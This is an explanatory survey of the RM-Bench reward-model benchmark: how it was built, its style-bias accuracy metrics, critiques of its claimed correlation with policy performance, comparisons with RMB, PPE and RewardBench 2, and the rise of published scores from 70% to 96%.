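# How RM-Bench Was Received: Its Use and Criticism Among Reward Model Benchmarks

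## What does RM-Bench test, and what did its authors claim for it?

RM-Bench tests reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. It has 1,327 prompts, each with correct and incorrect answers in three styles, and measures how often a reward model gives the correct answer the higher score. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built the test around two weaknesses of existing reward models: they miss small errors, and they score long or heavily formatted answers too highly. The paper came out in October 2024, and ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it for an oral presentation in 2025. The paper also claimed that a reward model's score on RM-Bench predicts how well a language model trained with that reward model will perform, but its evidence for this was much weaker than its evidence for the two weaknesses.

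### Reward models and their uses

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement, since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The usual recipe, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set out, starts with preference data. Labellers see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developer then copies a language model, gives the copy a final layer that outputs a single score, and trains it on the labelled pairs. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$, a rejected answer $y_r$ and a reward model $R$, the loss is

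$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the two answers get equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind.

The formula uses only the gap, not the reason for the labeller's choice, so rewarding any feature that tends to go with the chosen answer, such as length, will lower the loss. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work which found that the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. A tendency to prefer longer or more formatted answers whatever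 their content is called style bias.

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy model, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model can also be used without further training in best-of-N sampling, where the policy model writes N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the reward model's mistakes affect the answers. For example, if it gives padded answers higher scores, RLHF trains the policy model to pad.

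Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained model can itself serve as a reward model. Its implicit score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability under a reference model, usually the model before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. The full expression has another term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

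### Building the answer pairs

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in March 2024, was the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Its four main sections contain 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It measures pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher (guessing gives 50%). Many of its chat pairs set a strong model against a weak one, such as GPT-4 Turbo against the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca. Liu and colleagues objected that a reward model can pass such items by recognizing the stronger model's style without detecting any error. The objection is fair for the easier chat items but less so for the rest, because RewardBench also pairs correct code with buggy code and includes chat items written to fool automated judges.

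Liu and colleagues wanted the two answers in each pair to differ in little besides substance, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write both in most of RM-Bench. They kept RewardBench's broad coverage by including four domains.

The Chat prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. The team removed 286 that were unrelated to factual knowledge, leaving 519. They had GPT-4o answer each one, then used it to produce a copy of the answer with a factual error. Human annotators checked that the original was right and the copy wrong, and dropped the prompt if either check failed, which eliminated most of the 519.

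For Math and Code, the team had GPT-4o attempt each problem several times. They checked its attempts at MATH benchmark problems against known answers and its attempts at HumanEvalPack programming tasks with unit tests. They kept one right and one wrong answer per problem, and discarded any problem that GPT-4o always solved or always failed. The wrong answers are therefore mistakes that a capable model made without being asked to, which are closer to what a reward model is given in training than inserted errors are.

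In 284 of the 441 safety items, the request is harmful, the correct answer is a refusal by GPT-4o, and the incorrect answer is a harmful response from a different model. In the other 157, the request only sounds harmful, like a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the correct answer helps while the incorrect one refuses. The safety prompts come mainly from XSTest, a collection made to catch models that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and from other sets of requests that a model should refuse.

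One Chat item illustrates what RM-Bench tests. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, and the correct answer says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the two versions almost the same score, 4.48 for the correct answer and 4.47 for the wrong one. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

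To vary the style, Liu and colleagues started from GPT-4o's normal output, which tends to be long and full of Markdown (headings, bold type, lists). They had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarise that into a concise one. Each prompt has three correct and three incorrect answers, one in each style. The difference in length between styles is much larger in some domains than in others. Correct Chat answers average 40 tokens (word fragments) in the concise style and 423 in the Markdown style, while correct Code answers average 503 and 664. Correct and incorrect answers in the same style can also differ in length, as the incorrect Markdown answers in Chat average 489 tokens.

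### Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy

With three versions on each side, every prompt yields nine comparisons, which Liu and colleagues arrange in a 3×3 matrix.

| | Incorrect answer: concise | Incorrect answer: detailed | Incorrect answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

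Easy accuracy averages the three cells where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy averages the three where both answers have the same style, and Hard accuracy averages the three where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

A scorer that ignores content and always scores the more elaborate answer higher gets every Easy comparison right and every Hard comparison wrong. If it guesses on Normal comparisons, it gets about 50% on those and about 50% overall, the same as random guessing. The separate Easy, Normal and Hard scores distinguish it from a scorer that guesses on every comparison. If it instead gave exactly equal scores to answers in the same style, it would get 0% on Normal and 33% overall, because the scoring code in the project's repository, THU-KEG's *RM-Bench*, counts a tie as a failure.

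Conversely, a scorer that always favours the plainer answer gets 0% on Easy and 100% on Hard, so high Hard accuracy indicates good judgement only if Easy and Normal accuracy are also high.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the four domain scores. The paper's table of dataset statistics lists 129 prompts for Chat, 228 for Code, 441 for Safety and 529 for Math, so one Chat prompt affects the overall score about as much as four Math prompts.

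Some of the counts in the October 2024 paper are inconsistent. The text describes a final Chat set of 183 items, but the table lists 129. The paper's Chat scores fit the larger number. One reward model's Hard accuracy of 33.88% equals 186 correct out of 549 comparisons, or three for each of 183 items. A set of 129 items would give 387 comparisons, and no whole number of correct answers out of 387 comes to 33.88%. Later work, including that of Wang and colleagues and the paper *RightDiff* (2026), uses 129 items. So the first Chat scores probably come from a larger set than the one now in use, and a gap of a point or two between a 2024 score and a later one may not reflect a real difference in accuracy. For Math, the paper reports 529 items, although it also reports only 447 source prompts and at most one pair from each. RewardBench's math subset has exactly 447 items, so the error may be in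 the number of source prompts rather than the final count.

### The results of October 2024

Liu and colleagues listed results for 36 reward models, the best of which averaged 70.1%. Reward models have since scored as high as 96.0%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
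| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B classifier, Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

Twenty-six of the 36 reward models scored below 50% on Hard accuracy. A model that couldn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones would score about 50% in all three columns, so that inability is an unlikely explanation for the low Hard scores. The Tulu classifier in the bottom row comes close to the pure style scorer in the worked example.

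According to the abstract, state-of-the-art models average "only 46.6%" under interference from style. That figure is the Hard accuracy of a single reward model, which had the best overall average. Other models did better on Hard comparisons, including Nvidia's Nemotron at 56.1%. The two models with the highest Hard scores, just under 70%, were more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones, so a preference for plainer answers probably helped them.

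The 46.6% is also an average of very different domain scores. The Skywork model's Hard accuracy was 33.9% in Chat, 28.4% in Math and 30.7% in Code, which implies roughly 93% in Safety. In Math, it picked the right solution 65.9% of the time when the styles matched, but only 28.4% of the time when the wrong solution looked more elaborate. Safety was much easier because a refusal and a harmful answer have little in common. Without Safety, the model's overall average drops from 70.1% to 61.5%. Code was the hardest domain overall, and no reward model on the list averaged above 59.4% in it.

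Liu and colleagues also examined Nemotron, which rates correctness and verbosity separately and should in principle be able to distinguish them. They plotted the two ratings against each other and found that the correctness ratings of right and wrong answers separated clearly only in Safety. In Math and Code, these ratings overlapped heavily, so rating verbosity separately had not enabled the model to detect errors reliably.

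The paper also compared DPO models with sequence classifiers, its term for ordinary reward models that output a score directly. The Tulu 2.5 series of open models includes one of each kind for each of four preference datasets. The DPO model scored higher on all four, with 62.1% against 60.1% on one dataset and 57.5% against 52.2% on another. This advantage depended on the reference model. When only the trained model's probabilities were used, the DPO scores dropped to between 44.6% and 54.4%, below the classifiers. The paper suggests that DPO may make better reward models, but four pairs from one model family are narrow evidence for this, and the highest-scoring model overall was a classifier.

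### The claim to predict training results

A benchmark like this is useful to a developer if reward models that score better on it produce better policy models. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the four Tulu 2.5 classifiers, which differ in their preference data: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, StackExchange, Chatbot Arena and Nectar, sampled down to 60,000 examples for comparability. Each classifier had been used to train a policy model through PPO, with the same hyperparameters. They measured how far each policy model had moved from a common baseline on two tests of mathematics and reasoning, two of code and two of safety. They then compared these results with the reward models' Hard accuracy in Math and Safety and their Normal accuracy in Code. They used Normal accuracy for Code because, they argued, code answers mostly share one style.

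The Pearson correlation was r = 0.55, with p = 0.07. For RewardBench, the same procedure gave r = 0.21, with p = 0.51.

In the body of the paper, Liu and colleagues call the correlation of 0.55 "a moderate positive correlation trending toward significance", which is fair. It accounts for about 30% of the variance. In the abstract, however, they write that RM-Bench "strongly correlates with policy model performance", and they kept those words on the ICLR page. The p-values are consistent with twelve data points, from four reward models in three task areas. Even if all twelve were independent, which they aren't, the 95% interval would run from just below zero to about 0.85. It overlaps much of the interval for RewardBench, which runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. The result favors RM-Bench but doesn't establish that it predicts policy model performance better than RewardBench does.

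The correlation also relies on Hard accuracy, which a model can raise by favouring plainer solutions. The classifier trained on Nectar mostly did this in Math. It had the highest Hard accuracy of the four, 63.6%, so the correlation counts it as the best judge of mathematics in the group, but its Normal accuracy was the lowest, at 47.8%, and its Easy accuracy was 32.1%. Some prompts also overlap, because XSTest supplied items for RM-Bench's Safety domain and was one of the two safety tests for the policy models. This makes the prediction easier, but it doesn't bias the comparison with RewardBench, which also draws on XSTest.

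The paper also found that higher Hard accuracy in Chat was associated with policy models whose scores fell less when Arena-Hard-Auto, an outside evaluation, corrected for length and formatting. Higher RM-Bench scores were associated with larger gains from best-of-N sampling on code and mathematics problems. The first link is more believable because both the benchmark and the outcome concern style, but it too rests on the same four classifiers.

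In an appendix on limitations, Liu and colleagues concede that the correlation may not hold when policy models differ in base model, training algorithm or hyperparameters, as they do in most situations where a developer would want to choose a reward model. Later studies tested this directly. Liu and colleagues also list biases that RM-Bench leaves out. One of their Tulu reward models strongly favoured answers that contained only code, and others might reward a stock phrase such as "think step by step". A reward model could have either bias and still do well on all nine comparisons.

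## How did other reward model benchmarks differ from RM-Bench, and do they rank models differently?

Three reward model benchmarks, RMB, PPE and RM-Bench, appeared in October 2024, each in response to RewardBench and not to one another. The RMB and PPE papers both name RewardBench as the only earlier benchmark. RewardBench 2 followed in June 2025, late enough to be compared with all three. The four benchmarks rank reward models in much the same order when the models range from broken to good. But among the public reward models that a developer would choose between, RM-Bench's ranking agrees only loosely with the others.

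### RMB

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) criticized RewardBench for covering too few kinds of request and for measuring pairwise accuracy, even though reward models are used in training to reward the best answers. Their benchmark covers 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. The prompts come mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 14 language models of widely varying strength wrote the answers.

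To decide which answers were better, GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then rated every answer on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues left out the obvious cases by pairing only answers whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points, which gave over 18,000 pairs. They also made best-of-N lists, each with one winner and at least two losers. A reward model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser, which is harder than judging a pair. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average in RM-Bench's first results, got 78.1% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 62.7% of the lists.

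The labels come from GPT-4, and people often disagree with them. Three annotators who judged a sample of 200 pairs agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Agreement with RewardBench's labels was 74.8% and 89.1%, respectively. This is less of a problem for RM-Bench because unit tests and known answers determine the labels for its Code and Math items.

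RMB also counts style as part of what makes an answer good, whereas RM-Bench treats it only as a distraction. Zhou and colleagues point out that people want a concise answer when they ask for a summary but not necessarily when they ask for a story. A reward model that gives fuller answers higher scores could therefore do better on some RMB items but have lower Hard accuracy on RM-Bench.

### PPE

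In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They wanted an inexpensive test that would predict the outcome of RLHF, which nobody had shown RewardBench could do. They checked PPE against real training runs and chose its contents to resemble what a reward model scores during training.

One half consists of 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 strong models, with prompts in more than 121 languages. A reward model scores a point when it prefers the answer that the voter preferred. Frick and colleagues also check whether its scores rank the 20 models in the same order as the votes.

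The other half has 2,555 prompts from five established tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers, and the test's own checker marked each one right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. They then measured how often the reward model's favourite answer is correct as the number of candidates $K$ grows from 1 to 32:

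$$\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} R(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $S_K$ is a random sample of $K$ answers, $R$ is the reward model's score, and $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A bigger sample is more likely to contain a right answer, but also a wrong answer that the reward model badly overrates. The curve keeps rising for a good reward model but eventually falls for one that scores such wrong answers above right ones. Many curves fell on the programming test. RM-Bench can't detect this because its three wrong answers to a prompt are versions of the same wrong answer.

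PPE also has ordinary pairs of right and wrong answers, and Frick and colleagues ran a baseline on them that favours the longer answer. The baseline was correct 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on programming. So a reward model with a strong length bias loses accuracy on PPE too, although the developer can't tell from the score that length was the reason.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) comes largely from the Allen Institute for AI, which also produced the original RewardBench. It was meant to fix two problems with earlier benchmarks. Leading reward models could barely raise their scores on the original RewardBench, and most benchmarks, including that one, took their prompts from tests that developers also use on policy models. If the same problems appear in both, a correlation between a reward model's score and a policy model's performance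 may partly reflect the overlap.

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions from real chatbot users. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests to make sure none overlapped. The benchmark has six equally weighted domains: factuality, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the answer addresses the question), precise instruction following (such as answering without the letter "u"), and ties.

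In every domain except Ties, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. This format accounts for some of reward models' drop of about 20 points from RewardBench. If comparisons were independent, a reward model that is right in 80% of two-way comparisons would score the right answer above all three wrong ones only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The Ties domain has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose it gives "red" 5 points, "green" 1 and "brown" 0. The order is correct, but red leads green by 4 points while green leads brown by only 1. In RLHF, those scores would push a policy model toward always answering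 "red". RM-Bench has no equivalent because each of its prompts has one correct answer, written in three styles.

These formats matter more for judges that compare answers two at a time than for reward models that score each answer separately. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the judge compares each PPE pair twice with the order swapped, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. On RewardBench 2, the judge gets an item right only if it prefers the right answer to every wrong one. A judge's scores on two benchmarks can therefore differ because of these scoring rules as well as the content.

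### Inserted errors and natural ones

Frick and colleagues objected to test pairs whose wrong answers are made by altering a right answer or rewriting the prompt to force a mistake, because such errors may not resemble those a policy model makes during training. They were criticising earlier work, but the objection also applies to RM-Bench's inserted errors in Chat and its 157 needless refusals in Safety, which GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be overcautious.

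The mistakes in Math and Code, which make up 757 of RM-Bench's 1,327 items, occurred naturally. Even in these domains, only one of the nine comparisons per prompt, Markdown against Markdown, is between two answers in their original form, because the other styles are rewrites.

RewardBench 2 provides evidence that the distinction matters. For its factuality domain, Malik and colleagues collected wrong answers that models gave naturally and wrong answers from models told to include subtle errors. They tested reward models on natural errors only, induced errors only, and a mixture, and the version with only natural errors was the hardest. The final set contains both kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few items.

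This suggests that RM-Bench's Chat domain is easier than a version with natural mistakes would be. Even so, the best reward model overall in 2024 got only about a third of the Hard comparisons in Chat right.

The same experiment is also relevant to Liu and colleagues' complaint that a reward model can pass RewardBench items by recognising the stronger model's style. Malik and colleagues compared taking all four answers from one model with taking them from a mixed pool. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. However, they had first sorted the pool by accuracy, so a strong model could supply wrong answers as well as right ones. In RewardBench's easiest chat items, the preferred answer always came from GPT-4 Turbo. Sorting by accuracy may fix most of the problem without limiting a benchmark to one model's writing.

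### How RewardBench 2's authors class RM-Bench

In their comparison of benchmarks, Malik and colleagues credit RM-Bench with covering several skills and measuring accuracy against known right answers, whereas RMB and the human votes in PPE measure agreement with a judge. They fault RM-Bench for lacking best-of-N items, prompts from real users and unseen prompts.

The paper is less consistent about RM-Bench's purpose. The main text groups it with RMB and PPE as a general benchmark, but an appendix groups it with two narrower benchmarks, which test robustness to typos and to other languages, and describes all three as "targeting a specific behavior or ability". The general label fits better because, although the style comparisons target one behaviour, Normal accuracy holds style fixed and measures error detection in four domains.

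The appendix also states that RM-Bench uses the same prompt pool as RewardBench. Readers can check this by comparing the sources that Liu and colleagues list with those that Lambert and colleagues list.

| Domain | RM-Bench's starting prompts | RewardBench's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 447 from MATH | 447 from PRM800K, which contains solutions to MATH problems |
| Code | 984 from HumanEvalPack | 984 from HumanEvalPack (164 in each of six languages) |
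| Safety | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, AI2 refusals | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, AI2 refusals |
| Chat | 805 from AlpacaEval | 290 from AlpacaEval, 105 from MT-Bench, 419 from LLMBar |

The claim holds for Math, Code and Safety, which supply 90% of RM-Bench's final items. It is only partly true of Chat, which counts for a quarter of the overall score. For Chat, RM-Bench started from a much larger share of AlpacaEval than RewardBench did, and it used neither MT-Bench nor LLMBar, the set written to fool automated judges. RM-Bench's answers are new in every domain, so a reward model that had memorised RewardBench's pairs would not be tested on the same pairs. But a developer would learn about as much from either benchmark about how the model handles unfamiliar requests.

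### Do the benchmarks rank reward models the same way?

Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on RM-Bench, PPE and both versions of RewardBench. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.98 with RewardBench scores and at 0.96 with RewardBench 2 scores. If those figures held generally, RM-Bench would provide almost no information beyond what RewardBench does.

These correlations depend heavily on three of the 17 models, which Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on data with the better and worse answers swapped. The three scored 56.4%, 50.7% and 33.1% on RM-Bench, while the other 14 scored between 65.9% and 71.2%. Almost any benchmark would put the three at the bottom, and a few points that far from the rest can produce a high correlation on their own. Without them, the correlation between RM-Bench and RewardBench falls to about 0.69. This figure and the others in the middle column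 below are new calculations from the scores listed in the RewardBench 2 paper.

| RM-Bench's correlation with | All 17 reward models (published) | Without the three weak ones (recalculated) | 24 public reward models (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
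| RMB | n/a | n/a | 0.15 |

Most of the remaining disagreement with RewardBench comes from two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained only on a preference dataset from the AI company Skywork, which they describe as producing very high scores on existing benchmarks. The two scored 88.3% and 87.1% on RewardBench, close to the best of the group. On RM-Bench they scored 67.3% and 66.1%, about the same as reward models that got 76% to 79% on RewardBench. Leaving out these two as well brings the correlation back up to 0.95. So in this small group, the two benchmarks differ mainly in how highly they score models trained only on Skywork's data.

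*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which came from a different group than RM-Bench, found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. It also compared 31 open reward models across seven benchmarks and described the correlations as weak. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the other benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes did not change.

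The last column of the table uses the scores they list for 24 earlier reward models of the ordinary scoring kind. It leaves out their own new models because the best of these scored so far above the rest on RM-Bench that they would dominate the result. Across the 24, RM-Bench's correlation with RewardBench is 0.39. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlate at 0.87 in the same group, so the lower correlation isn't simply due to the models being too alike for any two benchmarks to agree on them.

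The 0.39 correlation is imprecise. Even if the 24 reward models were independent, which they are not, the 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.7. Their RM-Bench scores also span only 11 points, so small measurement errors can change their ranking. The data are good evidence that the true correlation among public reward models is well below 0.98, but they don't determine its value.

Two of the 24 models show how style can reverse a ranking. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores higher than InternLM2-20B-Reward on RewardBench (94.3% to 90.2%) and RewardBench 2 (75.3% to 56.3%), but lower on RM-Bench (67.6% to 72.1%).

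| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |

When the styles match, InternLM2 and the Skywork model are only 2.3 points apart. InternLM2's lead comes mostly from the Hard comparisons, where it is 20.7 points ahead, though its lower score on the Easy ones offsets some of that. RM-Bench ranks the two differently from RewardBench largely because it penalises the Skywork model for favouring elaborate answers.

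Style may also explain why RM-Bench correlates more strongly with some benchmarks than with others. In both recalculated columns, its correlation is highest with the half of PPE that has checkable answers, where style doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. The correlation is lower with PPE's human votes and lowest with RMB's GPT-4 ratings, and both people and GPT-4 may give some credit for presentation. However, none of these studies isolated the effect of style on the correlations, and the benchmarks also differ in their prompts and answers.

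Liu, Zeng and colleagues advise against judging a reward model by any single benchmark. In September 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models* still tested its reward models on several: RewardBench 2, both halves of PPE, RMB and RM-Bench.

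## Who reported RM-Bench scores, and how quickly did they rise?

The best published score on RM-Bench rose from 70.1% in October 2024 to 96.0% in July 2025. Most scores come from papers that introduce a new reward model or training method and report RM-Bench alongside one to six other benchmarks. Reward models that reason before they judge raised the best score to about 85%. Skywork, which trained ordinary reward models on at least 26 million preference pairs, raised it to 96%. Skywork's models also improved on other benchmarks, so they are probably better judges in general. Papers calculate RM-Bench scores in different ways, so gaps of a few points between papers mean little.

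### Who used it, and for what

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, replaced RewardBench with RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The best reward models already scored above 95% on RewardBench, and some of its items contained clues to the preferred answer. In mathematics, for example, the preferred solution often put its result in a box, while the rejected one put it after the heading "# Answer". The paper called RM-Bench "a promising drop-in replacement". JudgeBench is a set of right and wrong answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

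In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated reward models on RM-Bench and RMB as well as RewardBench, and called RM-Bench the most reasoning-intensive of the three. *CDRRM* (2026) and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) use the same three benchmarks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues used RM-Bench specifically to test resistance to style bias.

Both descriptions of RM-Bench are fair, since Math and Code make up half of the overall score and the nine comparisons per prompt vary style. Only the styles of the answers change between difficulty levels, so a Hard comparison in Math requires no more mathematics than an Easy one. But some papers confuse the two descriptions. *CDRRM* describes each item as having three prompts of varying difficulty, and *Reason Only When Needed* links the difficulty levels to complex reasoning.

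Researchers continued to use RM-Bench in 2026, usually with other tests. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines it with RewardBench and JudgeBench, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it alongside both versions of RewardBench. *R-Align* (2026) instead compares two reward models on RewardBench 2, PPE's human votes and Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues, who created RM-Bench, announced a partnership with the evaluation platform AGI-Eval and said that all RM-Bench results were available there.

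### From 70% to 96%

The table lists the main steps. A generative reward model writes out a judgement, often with reasoning, while a scalar one returns only a number.

| Date | Reward model | Type | Overall | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 70.1 | 46.6 |
| May 2025 | HelpSteer3 multilingual model | Scalar | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| May 2025 | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Generative | 83.9 | 76.7 |
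| May 2025 | HelpSteer3 multilingual model, average of 32 judgements | Generative | 85.5 | 75.9 |
| By July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Generative | 85.3 | 80.2 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Scalar | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| September 2025 | Nvidia's Flexible Principles model | Generative | 86.2 | 83.4 |

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced Nvidia's September 2025 model in *RLBFF*. They described its score of 86.2% as top performance, but did not compare it with the Skywork-V2 models, which had scored higher two months earlier. In September 2026, the highest score in Wang, Donoway and Murfet's table of published reward models was still 96.0%. Most new models score far lower. The better of the two models in *Diffusion Reward Models*, also from September 2026, gets 68.8%, below the best score of 2024.

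### What reasoning contributed

RM-R1 models first decide whether a prompt is a chat request or a reasoning problem. For a chat request, they write criteria and judge both answers against them. For a reasoning problem, they solve it and compare the answers with their own solution. Chen and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for picking the right answer and −1 otherwise.

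RM-R1's method suits Math and Code, where a model that can find the right answer doesn't have to rely as much on how a response looks. The best RM-R1 model scored 91.8% in Math and 74.1% in Code, up from previous bests of about 73% and 63%.

The starting model also affected scores. Chen and colleagues built one series from ordinary Qwen chat models and another from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 reasoning examples. Which series has the higher-scoring 32-billion-parameter model depends on the benchmark.

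| Starting model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 32B | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen chat model, 7B | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 7B | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 |

The half-point gap on RewardBench is too small to mean much. The same pattern is clearer at 7B, where the reasoning-trained model trails by 5.1 points on RewardBench and 11.3 on RMB but leads by 2.2 on RM-Bench. A developer who looked only at RM-Bench would choose a model that is much worse at judging RMB's everyday requests.

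DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, scored 85.3% with no extra training when Liu and colleagues asked it to compare two answers. Reasoning helped with style bias in Math and Code, where the model was almost as accurate on the Hard comparisons as it was overall. It scored 93.0% on Hard comparisons and 93.6% overall in Math, and 72.5% and 72.7% in Code. The best reward model of October 2024 got 28.4% of the Hard Math comparisons right. In Chat and Safety, where DeepSeek-R1 could not judge the answers by working out a solution, its accuracy fell from 84.2% overall to 72.6% on Hard comparisons and from 90.7% to 81.5%, respectively.

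### What training data contributed

Besides reasoning, the choice of training data could also raise scores. The two main scalar models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and differed only in their training data. One was trained on English comparisons covering general requests, science and code, and the other on about 8,000 comparisons in 13 other languages. The multilingual model scored higher, 82.4% to 79.9%, although their Normal accuracy was almost the same.

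The difference was mostly due to length. When both the correct and incorrect answers were concise, the English-trained model was right 84.6% of the time and the multilingual one 84.7%. When the correct answer was concise and the incorrect one was detailed, their accuracy fell to 59.8% and 78.3%. The multilingual model was no better at detecting errors, but longer answers misled it less often.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, gathering 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Human annotators checked a small portion, using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples, and reward models helped filter the rest, leaving 26 million pairs. The model that scored 96.0% also learned from discarded pairs with the better and worse answers swapped. Careful selection seems to have mattered more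 than volume, because adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in an earlier version of the project barely improved the results.

### Does the rise reflect better judgement?

Skywork's models also improved on other benchmarks, by much more than they would have if they had only learned to do well on RM-Bench. The table compares three of them with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the highest average score of the earlier open reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested.

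| Benchmark | INF-ORM 70B | V2-Qwen3-8B | V2-Llama-3.1-8B | V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 64.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 64.4 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |

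The 92.8% model beat INF-ORM by 17.4 points on RM-Bench, 19.0 points on PPE's checkable answers, and more than 13 points on both the human votes and RMB. This is good evidence of a general improvement, though the RMB gain may have another explanation. Language models produced or checked many of Skywork's training labels, and human annotators agreed with RMB's GPT-4 labels only 75–78% of the time. A model that scores 89.3% on RMB may therefore have learned to judge as language models do.

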